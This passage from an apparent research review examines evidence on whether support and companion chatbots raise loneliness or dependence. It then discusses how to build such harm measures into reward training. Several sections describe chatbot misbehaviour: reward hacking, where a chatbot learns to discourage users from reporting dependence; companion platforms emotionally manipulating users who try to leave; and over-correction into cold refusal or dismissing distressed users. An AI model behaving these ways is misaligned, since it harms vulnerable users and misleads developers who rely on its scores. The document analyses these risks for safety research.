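Participants reported all four outcomes themselves, and only the amount of use comes from records. Some may understate their reliance on a chatbot out of embarrassment, and others may not notice that they are seeing less of their friends.

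### No symptom scale

Fang and colleagues list no symptom scale and no questionnaire on unwanted effects. The trial therefore can't show whether participants' depression or anxiety improved, how many participants deteriorated, or whether those whose symptoms improved also became more dependent.

The closest measure to a symptom score is a daily rating of emotional state, in which participants rated how pleasant or unpleasant and how calm or excited they felt. These ratings are more like the distress scores in current reward systems than like a PHQ-9 total. A person who sleeps badly and has little energy may still feel good after a pleasant chat each evening, so the daily rating could improve while the PHQ-9 total stays the same.

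The trial is good evidence that researchers can give harm scales to many chatbot users, and that the scales can differ in which changes they detect. Because it did not include a symptom score, it does not show whether the scales would detect harm that a falling symptom score hides. Adding the PHQ-9 and the 20-item NEQ would have roughly doubled the 30 questions in the four scales. That would be a burden in an app, but manageable in a trial that already asked people to fill in a survey every day for a month.

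## Whether relief, loneliness and attachment move together

If every user whose depression improved also became less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot, developers could measure depression and skip the harm scales. The four-week ChatGPT trial couldn't test this because it had no symptom scale. Several other studies measured mood or symptoms together with loneliness or attachment, and most randomly assigned participants.

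### Liking a chatbot and wanting it

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, run at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep wanting to play while enjoying it less and less. A rating given right after a chat mostly measures liking, while emotional dependence is closer to wanting.

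The researchers compared chatbots that differed in how far they sought a relationship with the user, for instance by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, or showing interest in the user's life. They controlled this with a steering vector *v*, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations that a language model computes while it processes text:

new activations = old activations + λ*v*

They trained *v* so that adding it makes warm, personal replies more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely. The multiplier λ sets the strength. The experiment used five versions of Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B, with λ ranging from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking).

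A written instruction would have been simpler than steering, but users can get a chatbot to stop following an instruction. In a simulated test, requests such as "act more like a tool" shifted models given a written instruction by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than 0.25 points for steered models.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. About 90% completed the trial. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered the health questionnaires again about a month later.

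In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging than before and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. But separation distress, a measure of attachment, rose over the month with every version, and slightly faster with the more relationship-seeking ones. The researchers measured it by asking each week how far people agreed that "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

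Much of that rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and some sadness is normal when a month-long routine ends. But everyone faced the same ending, so the timing can't explain why people with relationship-seeking versions were sadder than the others.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each person's liking and wanting changed:

- 45.2% came to like and want the chatbot more.
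- 18.1% came to like and want it less.
- 13.8% liked it more but wanted it less.
- 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers call a signal of dependency formation.

The last figure is lower than chance would produce. Wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%, so if the two were unrelated, about 28% of people (0.682 × 0.411) would show both. Liking and wanting therefore tended to move together. The classification also counts even a tiny change in either.

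The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. Giving people a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one led to an increase of about 4 percentage points, or one extra person in every 23, in the share who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. The increase was about 9 percentage points, or one in 11, when the relationship-seeking version was assigned to discuss emotional topics and the relationship-avoiding version politics. A support chatbot is likely to combine warmth and emotional topics too.

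### Attachment without better health

Participants completed four short scales before and after the four weeks: the PHQ-GAD-4, which has four questions on depression and anxiety; the five-item WHO-5 on well-being; the ULS-8; and the LSNS-6. Kirk and colleagues report their main results for two factors rather than for the separate scales. They derived these factors, which they call emotional health and social health, from a factor analysis of all 23 items and scored each person on both.

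| Outcome | What it covers | Difference, relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | How pleasant people felt just after a conversation | +2.53 points out of 100 |
| Emotional health | Depression, anxiety, well-being and some loneliness items | −0.00 SD (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | Loneliness and social contact | +0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.04 points out of 100 |
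| Reliance | Wanting to discuss problems between sessions, and acting on the chatbot's advice | +2.71 points out of 100 |
| Future use | Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 points out of 100 |

People felt a little better after talking to a relationship-seeking chatbot and became more attached to it, but their emotional health a month later was no different. The largest effect on emotional health within the interval is about 0.05 SD, which would be a quarter of a point on a PHQ-9 with a standard deviation of 5. The difference in separation distress is at least 0.12 SD, more than twice as large, because the standard deviation of a score between 0 and 100 can't exceed 50. The contrast therefore doesn't depend on one result narrowly reaching significance and the other narrowly missing it.

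The choice of score therefore decides which chatbot looks better to a developer. The relationship-seeking versions do better on mood right after a chat, although their advantage shrank over the month. A depression and anxiety score doesn't favour either kind, and only the attachment questions show the drawback of the relationship-seeking versions.

The reliance result is weaker evidence of harm than the separation distress result, because a patient doing well in therapy would also act on a therapist's advice. Separation distress is closer to emotional dependence, but that result comes from a single question that nobody has validated as a measure of dependence.

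Combining the scales also loses information. If people became less lonely but saw less of others, as in the ChatGPT trial, the two changes would partly cancel out in the social health score. A near-zero result therefore doesn't show whether scores on the ULS-8 and the LSNS-6 each stayed the same. Some loneliness items also count towards the emotional health score, which makes it harder to see whether loneliness and depression diverged.

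People assigned to emotional topics scored 8.61 points higher on reliance and 0.06 SD lower on emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference in emotional health would be about 0.3 points on the PHQ-9, too small for anyone to notice, but it is in the wrong direction for a chatbot meant to help.

People who discussed emotions for a month may have missed a benefit more than they were harmed. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only a single session, while those who discussed politics for a month did slightly better than the single-session group, by 0.09 SD. This comparison is not randomised, and the reported interval of 0.08 to 0.25 is not centred on 0.09, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

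Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, perhaps because people found the most effusive version off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a λ of 0.28, so ordinary chatbots may already be fairly close to the peak.

### Better mood without less loneliness

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) describes a preregistered experiment with 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, they texted every day with a supportive chatbot called Sam, texted with another first-year student they didn't know, or wrote one sentence in a journal. They answered the UCLA scale before the experiment and on day 15.

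UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that students felt less negative after chatting with the chatbot Sam than after journalling, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. Sam's messages contained more empathy than the human partners' messages, so a score for empathetic replies would also have favoured the chatbot. The researchers suggest that people may need to give support as well as receive it, and students did express more empathy to each other than to Sam.

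The comparison with human partners calls for caution. Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that the pairs met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and a third of the students in this group later exchanged contact details. Meeting a potential friend is surely part of why texting a person helped, but it means the human-partner condition involved more than exchanging messages. De Freitas (2026) adds in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

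These objections don't affect the comparison between Sam and the journal, which is the relevant one for a harm scale. The main weakness of that comparison is its small sample. With about 99 students per group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 SD, so the study could have missed a smaller fall in loneliness. The students were also not very lonely to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

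*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) measured loneliness with the full 20-item UCLA scale. It assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups.

The groups did differ on one measure, the desire to connect. After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.5 for the word-game group. The difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the higher scores as a desire to connect with other people, which would be a good sign. But the three items measure whether someone wants or needs conversation, support or company "right now", without specifying from whom, so a person who missed the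 chatbot could give the same answers.

Their results also show how far users' accounts can differ from their scores on a scale. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, with a correlation of 0.71 by day 21. But their scores on the social health scale showed no corresponding difference. A developer who only asked users whether the chatbot was good for their social life might mostly learn how humanlike they found it.

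### Relief that does not build up

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict both experiments. In one of its studies, people rated their loneliness before and after a single session in which they talked to a companion chatbot, talked to a person, watched videos online or did nothing. The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person did, and more than videos or doing nothing. Another study followed people for seven days.

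De Freitas's later review resolves most of the conflict. According to it, the benefit lasted through a week of daily use but did not build up from session to session, which indicates "acute rather than durable relief", and the chatbot worked better than journalling. Li's students got no such advantage, but they answered the UCLA scale the day after the two weeks ended, while De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness around each conversation. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better when researchers ask them right after an interaction.

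So a chatbot can ease a user's loneliness for an evening without making them any less lonely a month later. Neither set of experiments shows that the chatbot made anyone lonelier.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and detected any ChatGPT messages sent from the same account on other devices.

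Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group (p = 0.028). That group also reported more social support and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the study period, when participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

Using the standard deviation from the ChatGPT trial, 0.10 SD would be about 0.08 points on the ULS-8. Loneliness fell by about that much on average in that trial, which had no comparison group without a chatbot.

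The experiment found no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the benefits may be concentrated in people's social lives. That is plausible, but a significant effect on one scale and a non-significant effect on another don't establish that the two effects differ. At the follow-up, the 14-day group's emotional state was 0.076 SD better (p = 0.294). The two p-values imply a standard error of about 0.07 for each estimate, so the gap between 0.16 and 0.08 could easily be chance. Mood may also have improved, though the evidence for that is weaker.

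Problematic use was also 0.12 SD lower in the 14-day group at the follow-up, but this was not significant (p = 0.079).

Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks could earn a bonus of $80, compared with $5.71 for those who gave it up for one day. Some may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey of the study period, compared with 74% in the one-day group, and this difference could bias the result in either direction.

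The result also mostly concerns practical use. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of conversation topics. In written answers, some participants described asking family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI. A support chatbot could displace more contact with other people, since people often take their troubles to friends, or it could encourage users to seek such contact. The experiment can't show which.

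### A year of surveys and a year of posts

Two weeks may be too short for friendships to fade. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed adults in four English-speaking countries four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys. In any one survey, 26% to 30% of respondents used chatbots socially.

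People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased that use tended to feel more isolated four months after the increase. The second link appeared only in answers to a single question about feeling isolated from other people. With a broader measure of social connection, lower connection still preceded more chatbot use, but more chatbot use did not significantly precede lower connection.

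Folk and Dunn describe the broader measure as more stable, so it may react too slowly to show a change within four months. The single question is more sensitive but noisier. It has one advantage here, because a user who counts the chatbot as company should still report feeling isolated from other people. Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory. An unmeasured factor, such as a worsening illness, could also have led people both to use chatbots more and to feel more isolated later.

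Yuan and colleagues looked for longer-term effects in what people wrote. They identified 3,451 Reddit users who mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika community. They matched these people with similar users of general chatbots, users of voice assistants and people who hadn't posted about AI at all. They then estimated the effect as a difference in differences:

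effect = (after − before for Replika users) − (after − before for matched users)

This comparison accounts for lasting differences between the groups, such as Replika users having always been lonelier. By this measure, Replika users came to write more about relationships, but their language also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

The method can't remove the effect of an event that happens to one group at about the time they start using Replika. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the 18 users researchers interviewed often turned to companions during periods of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. Someone who downloads Replika after a divorce would probably write more about loneliness that year even without the app. A user's first post in a Replika community also may not mark when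 they started using it, and joining a place where people discuss their feelings could itself change what they write. The study is a reason to watch for deterioration among companion users, but it is weak evidence that Replika causes it.

Surveys of existing companion users have the same limitation. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found lower well-being among people with limited social networks who seek emotional support from companions, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). Those people may have sought support because they were already doing badly.

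### Why the results conflict

The randomised experiments mostly disagree because they asked different questions at different times.

| Study | Comparison | Mood or symptoms | Loneliness or contact | Attachment or later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Companion or other activities, one session | Not the main outcome | Less lonely right after | Not the main outcome |
| Li | Chatbot or journal, two weeks | Less negative mood after chats | No significant difference | More likely to continue than with the journal |
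| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games, three weeks | No mood scale | No significant difference | 22% continued, compared with 62% for word games |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding chatbot, four weeks | Better mood after chats, no difference in emotional health | No difference in social health | More separation distress |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days or one day without AI | No significant difference | Less lonely and more contact without AI | No significant difference in problematic use |

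Results for the same chatbot can depend on the comparison group, so a study could correctly find a companion chatbot helpful compared with an evening alone and harmful compared with time with a friend. On loneliness, Sam did no better than a journal and worse than a fellow student. Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots with each other, so their experiment can't show whether having a chatbot is better than having none.

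Who takes part matters as much, and most people in these experiments had not sought out a companion. Only 14 of the 65 Replika users who answered Guingrich and Graziano's follow-up had kept using it. That is reassuring about the average volunteer, but not about someone who downloads Replika because they have nobody to talk to. The UBC researchers also point out that students have plenty of chances to meet people and that a chatbot might do more for isolated older adults.

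Attachment may also depend on the product. A review by De Freitas cites an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, such as making them feel guilty. He argues that these tactics keep users by making them feel responsible for the chatbot, in addition to any comfort it gives them. A chatbot without these tactics may produce less attachment.

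Sometimes the measures move together. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which students given a wellness chatbot improved in well-being, became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students without it. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues in which people who used chatbots for social and emotional purposes became more attached to them but not more dependent, and grew fonder of spending time with other people. Attachment alone therefore does not show that a user is withdrawing from others.

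### What randomisation has and has not shown

The strongest evidence of divergence is for attachment and emotional health. Kirk and colleagues' experiment was large, few people dropped out, and a randomly assigned change in the chatbot's style increased separation distress without changing emotional health. Li's experiment also provides randomised evidence that momentary mood and loneliness diverge, but its groups were smaller and its scales cover different periods. Zhao and colleagues provide randomised evidence that AI use affects loneliness, but not that it affects loneliness and mood differently.

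The more worrying claims, that companion chatbots make people lonelier over a year or worsen depression, come from studies without random assignment. The claims are plausible enough to justify long follow-ups, but these studies can't be used to estimate how much harm a chatbot does.

None of these experiments found that a chatbot improved symptoms while making people lonelier or more dependent, the pattern that would most clearly justify adding harm scales to a symptom reward. Kirk and colleagues had the best chance of finding it, because they measured depression, anxiety and attachment in the same people. However, their participants came from the general population and did not have to be depressed or anxious, so many probably had few symptoms that could improve. The study also screened for depression and anxiety with only four questions, fewer than the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 use, and took its attachment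 items from research on human relationships instead of a validated scale of chatbot dependence.

Their published averages also don't show whether the same people improved and became attached. Suppose 30% of a chatbot's users improve on a symptom scale and 20% become more dependent. The share who do both could be from zero to 20%. At zero, the chatbot helps some people and creates dependence in others, while at 20%, everyone who becomes dependent also feels better. A symptom reward would then count all the dependent users as successes. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to link each person's change in symptoms to their change in dependence, in a sample with enough symptoms to improve.

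## Combining harm scales with a symptom reward

To account for dependence, a developer can subtract a dependence score from the symptom reward, cap dependence during training, or leave dependence out of training and test for it before release. Suppose training could produce either of two policies. Policy A lowers users' average PHQ-9 score by 5.0 points and raises their average dependence score by 0.30 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Policy B lowers the PHQ-9 score by 4.2 points and raises the dependence score by 0.05. Training on the symptom reward alone would select Policy A.

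### Putting a price on dependence

A weighted sum multiplies the rise in dependence by a weight *w* and subtracts it from the relief:

score = fall in PHQ-9 − *w* × rise in dependence

A scores 5.0 − 0.30*w* and B scores 4.2 − 0.05*w*, where *w* is the number of PHQ-9 points the developer counts as equal to one point of dependence. The two scores are equal when *w* = 0.8 / 0.25 = 3.2, so A scores higher only if *w* is below 3.2.

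A weighted sum of symptom and harm scores is easy to use, because any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it without modification. However, no published scale supplies the weight to give harm relative to symptoms. Validation studies test whether a scale measures dependence, not how much depression a person would accept to avoid it.

Dividing each score by its standard deviation isn't a neutral way to combine them, because the weights then reflect only how much participants' answers varied. With a standard deviation of 5 for the PHQ-9 and the 0.73 that Fang and colleagues found for dependence, one point of dependence counts as much as 5 / 0.73 = 6.8 PHQ-9 points, and B ranks higher. If the standard deviation for dependence were 1.6, one point would count as much as 3.1 PHQ-9 points and A would rank higher, although dependence would be no less harmful. Asking patients and clinicians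 which outcome they would choose would give a more defensible weight, though they would probably disagree.

No research team appears to have published a support agent trained with both a symptom scale and a validated harm scale. Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) report in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* that even evaluations of finished chatbots have mostly focused on symptoms and rarely monitored harms. Two existing systems use weighted sums that come fairly close to combining the two kinds of scale.

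*TherapyGym* adds up nine therapist skills, each rescaled to 0–1, and subtracts 0.1 for each of four safety failures: giving medical advice, or failing to address a crisis, abuse or trouble functioning. One point on a skill's original 0–6 scale is worth 0.17, so improving one skill by a point more than offsets the penalty for ignoring a crisis. With the penalty, the average rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 before training to 0.13, compared with 0.43 after training without it. Penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often made the total reward negative early on and destabilised training. The researchers therefore chose the weight largely to keep training stable, rather than to reflect how bad it is to ignore a crisis.

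The agent that Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, describe is meant to give "support without dependency". It drafts five replies and sends the one with the best total:

1.00 × autonomy − 1.00 × dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

The researchers set these weights by hand. Four small language models estimate the scores from the text, so users don't fill in a questionnaire. The total rose by 0.25 compared with an ordinary fine-tuned model, but dependency risk fell only from 2.33 to 2.30. This drop accounts for about a tenth of the gain, and less coercion accounts for about four-fifths. Anyone who saw only the total could easily think the system reduced dependence much more than it did.

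### A limit that the policy must respect

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the price with a limit *d* for each harm scale *i*:

maximise E[relief] subject to E[harm*ᵢ*] ≤ *dᵢ* for every *i*

E is the average over users. A limit of 0.10 on the rise in dependence excludes A and selects B. The developer still has to choose the limit, but a clinician can discuss it using the dependence scale alone. Greater symptom improvement also can't make up for exceeding the limit. If an improved version of A lowered the PHQ-9 by 7 points with the same rise in dependence, a weighted sum with a weight of 5 would rank it above B, but the limit would still exclude it.

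Training enforces the limit with a multiplier λ for each harm scale. The policy maximises

E[relief] − Σ λ*ᵢ* (E[harm*ᵢ*] − *dᵢ*)

and after each round the algorithm updates every multiplier:

λ*ᵢ* ← max(0, λ*ᵢ* + η × (measured harm*ᵢ* − *dᵢ*))

The multiplier therefore rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls once it complies. The step size η sets how fast.

With η = 5 and λ starting at 0, policy A wins the first four rounds. It exceeds the limit by 0.20 each time, so λ rises by 1 a round until it reaches 4. This is above 3.2, so B takes over. B is 0.05 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.25 a round until it reaches 3.0 and A wins again. From then on the algorithm uses B for four rounds and A for one, which gives an average rise in dependence of exactly 0.10. λ moves back and forth across 3.2 without the developer having to set that value. But the limit also leaves room for some use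 of A, which the developer may not have intended.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its replies. The researchers collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness, trained a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second, and balanced the two with a multiplier that changed during training. They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The very high and very low weights sacrificed one goal to the other, and the moderate ones still did worse than the changing multiplier. After three rounds of training, human raters judged 2.5% of replies to the test prompts harmful, down from 53% at the start.

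That is a strong result for the harms they studied, such as hate speech or help with a crime, which a rater can see in a single reply. Dependence builds up over weeks, and each reply may look harmless. Their training also covered only single-turn exchanges.

Researchers still build on the method, and several of their changes matter for a support chatbot:

- *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives each limited objective its own multiplier, as a developer with several harm scales would need. It also deals with whether the last policy of a run settles down, which the alternation between A and B shows is not guaranteed.
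- *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the multiplier. In the example, a cap below 3.2 would leave A in place with the limit broken.
- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only when a batch's average cost exceeds the limit. To prefer B to A, the penalty would have to be above 0.8 / 0.20 = 4.
- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model as it is and applies the trade-off while the model writes its replies.

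One reason to want such alternatives is the amount of training that Dai and colleagues' method requires. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that the method involves training three models: the reward model, the cost model and the chatbot. Using a separate cost model for each of three harm scales would bring the total to five.

Sampling error can also put a measured average within the limit when the true average exceeds it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) therefore requires the limit to hold with high confidence. If individual changes in dependence have a standard deviation of 0.73, a developer who measures B's rise as 0.05 needs about 580 users to be 95% confident that the true rise is below 0.10.

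A limit on harm also does not fix a badly chosen reward. *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025) proposes constrained training for emotional support, with a limit on emotional and ethical risk. It reports no experiments, and its agent would mainly maximise engagement. Heavier use was associated with more dependence in the ChatGPT trial, so such an agent might keep pushing risk up to the limit throughout training.

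### When the average hides a dependent minority

An average rise of 0.10 could mean that half of all users moved one of five answers up by a step, or that 5% of users rose by 2.0 and the rest did not change. Users in that 5% would go from a typical score of 1.45 to 3.45, which is serious, but a limit on the average would not distinguish the two cases.

Dai and colleagues first required every reply to be harmless. They replaced this rule with a limit on average harm because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible reply. However, an average is poorly suited to rare, serious harm.

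The remedy is to limit the share of users above a threshold. If the threshold is an average answer of 3 and the limit is 1%, the condition is

P(dependence ≥ 3) ≤ 0.01

The method stays the same because the share is an average, with each user's harm scored as 1 at or above the threshold and 0 below it. The policy that moves 5% of users to 3.45 now fails, and the one that moves half of all users up one step on one answer passes, unless many of them start just below 3. Some users may be above the threshold before they start, so the limit should apply to new cases. The limit on the average is also worth keeping, because the share doesn't change when a policy moves many users from 1.5 to 2.9.

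Manir and Oates already report the proportion of replies whose estimated dependency risk exceeds a threshold, but they use it only for evaluation.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compare the whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model and let developers give more weight to the worst cases. One version uses only the average cost within the worst share of cases. In the example, the worst 5% of users have an average rise of 2.0 under one policy and 0.20 under the other. The researchers tested their method on harmful replies. A model trained with this version had a higher average cost than one trained with Dai and colleagues' method, but its worst replies scored better. It also won fewer comparisons on helpfulness.

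Training has little data on rare cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment. *TherapyGym* used 64 simulated conversations for each update of its chatbot. At that rate, about nine in ten updates would include no user with these signs. The algorithm would have to average over many updates, as Dai and colleagues do when they estimate cost, or include vulnerable users more often than they occur and correct for their overrepresentation.

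### Whether lower loneliness should earn reward

There is a case for rewarding a chatbot when its users become less lonely. Loneliness is painful in itself, and a chatbot that helped someone make up with a sister would otherwise get no credit for it. But the chatbot could get this reward in easier ways than improving users' relationships. In the earlier ULS-8 example, a user who began to count the chatbot as company scored 0.38 points lower without seeing anyone more often. A reward for lower loneliness would reinforce whatever chatbot behavior led to that drop.

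*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) highlights one type of companion chatbot user identified by Liu and colleagues, the "satisfied dependents", who report less loneliness and more problematic use. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) adds that relying on AI for emotional support may contribute to isolation over time. If a loneliness scale lets users count the chatbot as company, the reward should therefore penalise a rise in loneliness but give no credit for a fall.

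If a developer penalises each user's rise in score separately and ignores falls, random error alone produces a penalty. With the ULS-8 figures used earlier, users whose loneliness has not changed would show an average rise of 0.17 points when apparent falls are counted as zero. That is several times the differences Fang and colleagues reported between text and voice. Limiting the rise in the group's average avoids this problem, because errors in the two directions cancel.

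Penalising only rises in loneliness still gives the chatbot an incentive to become the user's companion, since it can keep the loneliness score level by replacing friends the user loses. The developer therefore also needs a limit on the loss of human contact, measured with the LSNS-6, with users told to count only humans. If the product exists to relieve loneliness and some social reward is unavoidable, contact with people is the safer thing to reward. Even then, someone should check that the chatbot isn't earning that reward by sending users back to an abusive partner.

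### Whether a dependence penalty would teach coldness

Penalizing dependence can also penalize support. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) reports that users of companion chatbots tend to express dependence after disclosing a problem and receiving support. If those conversations receive a lower reward, training makes the chatbot less likely to give the replies they contain, including the ones that helped. The chatbot might learn to change the subject, or to give a helpline number at the first sign of distress and end the conversation.

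Suppose training could also produce policy C, a cold chatbot that lowers the PHQ-9 by only 3.0 points but reduces dependence by 0.10.

| Policy | Fall in PHQ-9 | Change in dependence | Score at *w* = 2 | Score at *w* = 5 | Score at *w* = 10 | With a limit of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | +0.30 | **4.4** | 3.5 | 2.0 | Excluded |
| B | 4.2 | +0.05 | 4.1 | **3.95** | 3.7 | **Chosen** |
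| C | 3.0 | −0.10 | 3.2 | 3.5 | **4.0** | Allowed, but less relief |

In a weighted sum, C beats B when *w* exceeds 8, because the reward keeps rising as dependence falls, however low it already is. With a limit, further reductions don't raise the reward once the policy complies, which is the best argument for using one here. The limit has to allow ordinary reliance, though. A limit of zero would exclude B, and C could win.

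Work on harmful replies suggests that over-correction is a risk. Dai and colleagues note that a model can be safe but unhelpful if it refuses to answer, and Chittepu and colleagues' stricter versions were also less helpful. But some warmth may be unnecessary. Kirk and colleagues found no loss of emotional health with their relationship-avoiding chatbots, though many of their participants probably had few symptoms. In Manir and Oates's system, supportiveness stayed at 3.62 while coercion fell, but dependency risk barely changed, so the result is weak evidence that a chatbot can reduce dependence without becoming colder.

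Dismissing people who need help is a greater danger than a cool tone, but it can go undetected on the scales. Suppose dependence would rise by 2.0 in 5% of users and not at all in the rest. If the chatbot drives that 5% away, the average rise among those who remain is zero. Developers should therefore keep everyone who started in the calculation and assume that those who left got no relief, unless they can reach them to find out. It is worth trying to reach them, because the assumption may be unfair to a chatbot whose users left after recovering.

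The safest items to penalise are the strong signs of harm listed earlier, such as failed attempts to cut down. *TherapyGym* also has a useful counterweight to penalties for dependence, because three of its four safety failures consist of not responding to something serious. A chatbot that closed the conversation when a user mentioned suicide would lose reward under that rule, even if it avoided a penalty for dependence.

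### Why one scale should stay out of training

A release test does not change the reward but rejects any finished policy that does too much harm. With a maximum rise of 0.10, A fails and B passes. The test can use scales that are too slow for training, such as a count of human contacts after three months. However, it does not guide training, so a developer who trains only on symptoms may repeatedly produce and reject policies like A. *TherapyGym*'s rate of 0.43 without a penalty is a reason to penalize at least some harms during training.

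Using every scale in training would also be a mistake, because the chatbot could learn to earn a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, which is called reward hacking. If a dependence score falls during training, users may be less dependent, or the chatbot may have learned to discourage them from reporting dependence. The same scale can't show which happened, but a scale that was never used in training has a better chance of doing so.

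Chittepu and colleagues first evaluated replies with the cost model they had used in training. By that measure, 97% of replies from the version that considers only the worst cases were safe, compared with 93% for Dai and colleagues' method. Chittepu and colleagues then tested the models on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that they had not used in training or in choosing between models, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The new version won 29% of comparisons and lost 25%, a gap well within the variation between training runs. HarmBench's requests are deliberately difficult, which may explain part of the difference between the two results, but the developer of a support chatbot would want to know about it before release.

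*TherapyGym* had a more encouraging result. It left two therapist skills out of the reward because human raters agreed too little on them, and the trained chatbot still improved on both. That makes it less likely that the chatbot had only learned to score well on the nine rewarded skills.

The scale held out of training should measure a related harm by a different method. If training uses the Craving items, scores on another set of craving items would probably be distorted in the same way. The adapted Negative Effects Questionnaire is a better choice, as is the LSNS-6 restricted to human contacts, unless the developer already uses it as a limit. Counting users whose depression worsens would require a different depression scale or an interview, because training has been lowering PHQ-9 scores.

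Two recent tests could serve as an inexpensive first screen. *CoMPASS* (2026) uses conversations in which the user withdraws from other people and becomes almost totally dependent, and tests whether the chatbot encourages this. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) uses simulated users with particular vulnerabilities and rates, among other things, whether the chatbot reinforces distorted beliefs or enables self-harm. A chatbot that fails either test should not proceed. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because CoMPASS's cases are deliberately extreme and neither test measures what happens to real users over a month.

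A held-out scale also becomes a less reliable check as the developer tests more candidates against it. Suppose ten candidate policies all truly raise dependence by 0.15, and the developer tests each on 330 users against the maximum allowed increase of 0.10. Each has about an 11% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about two in three. The developer should decide in advance how many candidates to test, and should retest any passing candidate with new users.

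## Using predicted or simulated questionnaire answers in training

A training algorithm can enforce a limit on loneliness or dependence only if it keeps receiving scores for them. Training uses thousands of scores, but few users will fill in a loneliness scale more often than every few weeks. Developers can try to supply the missing scores by predicting users' answers from their chats, or by having simulated users answer instead.

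### Why real answers come too late

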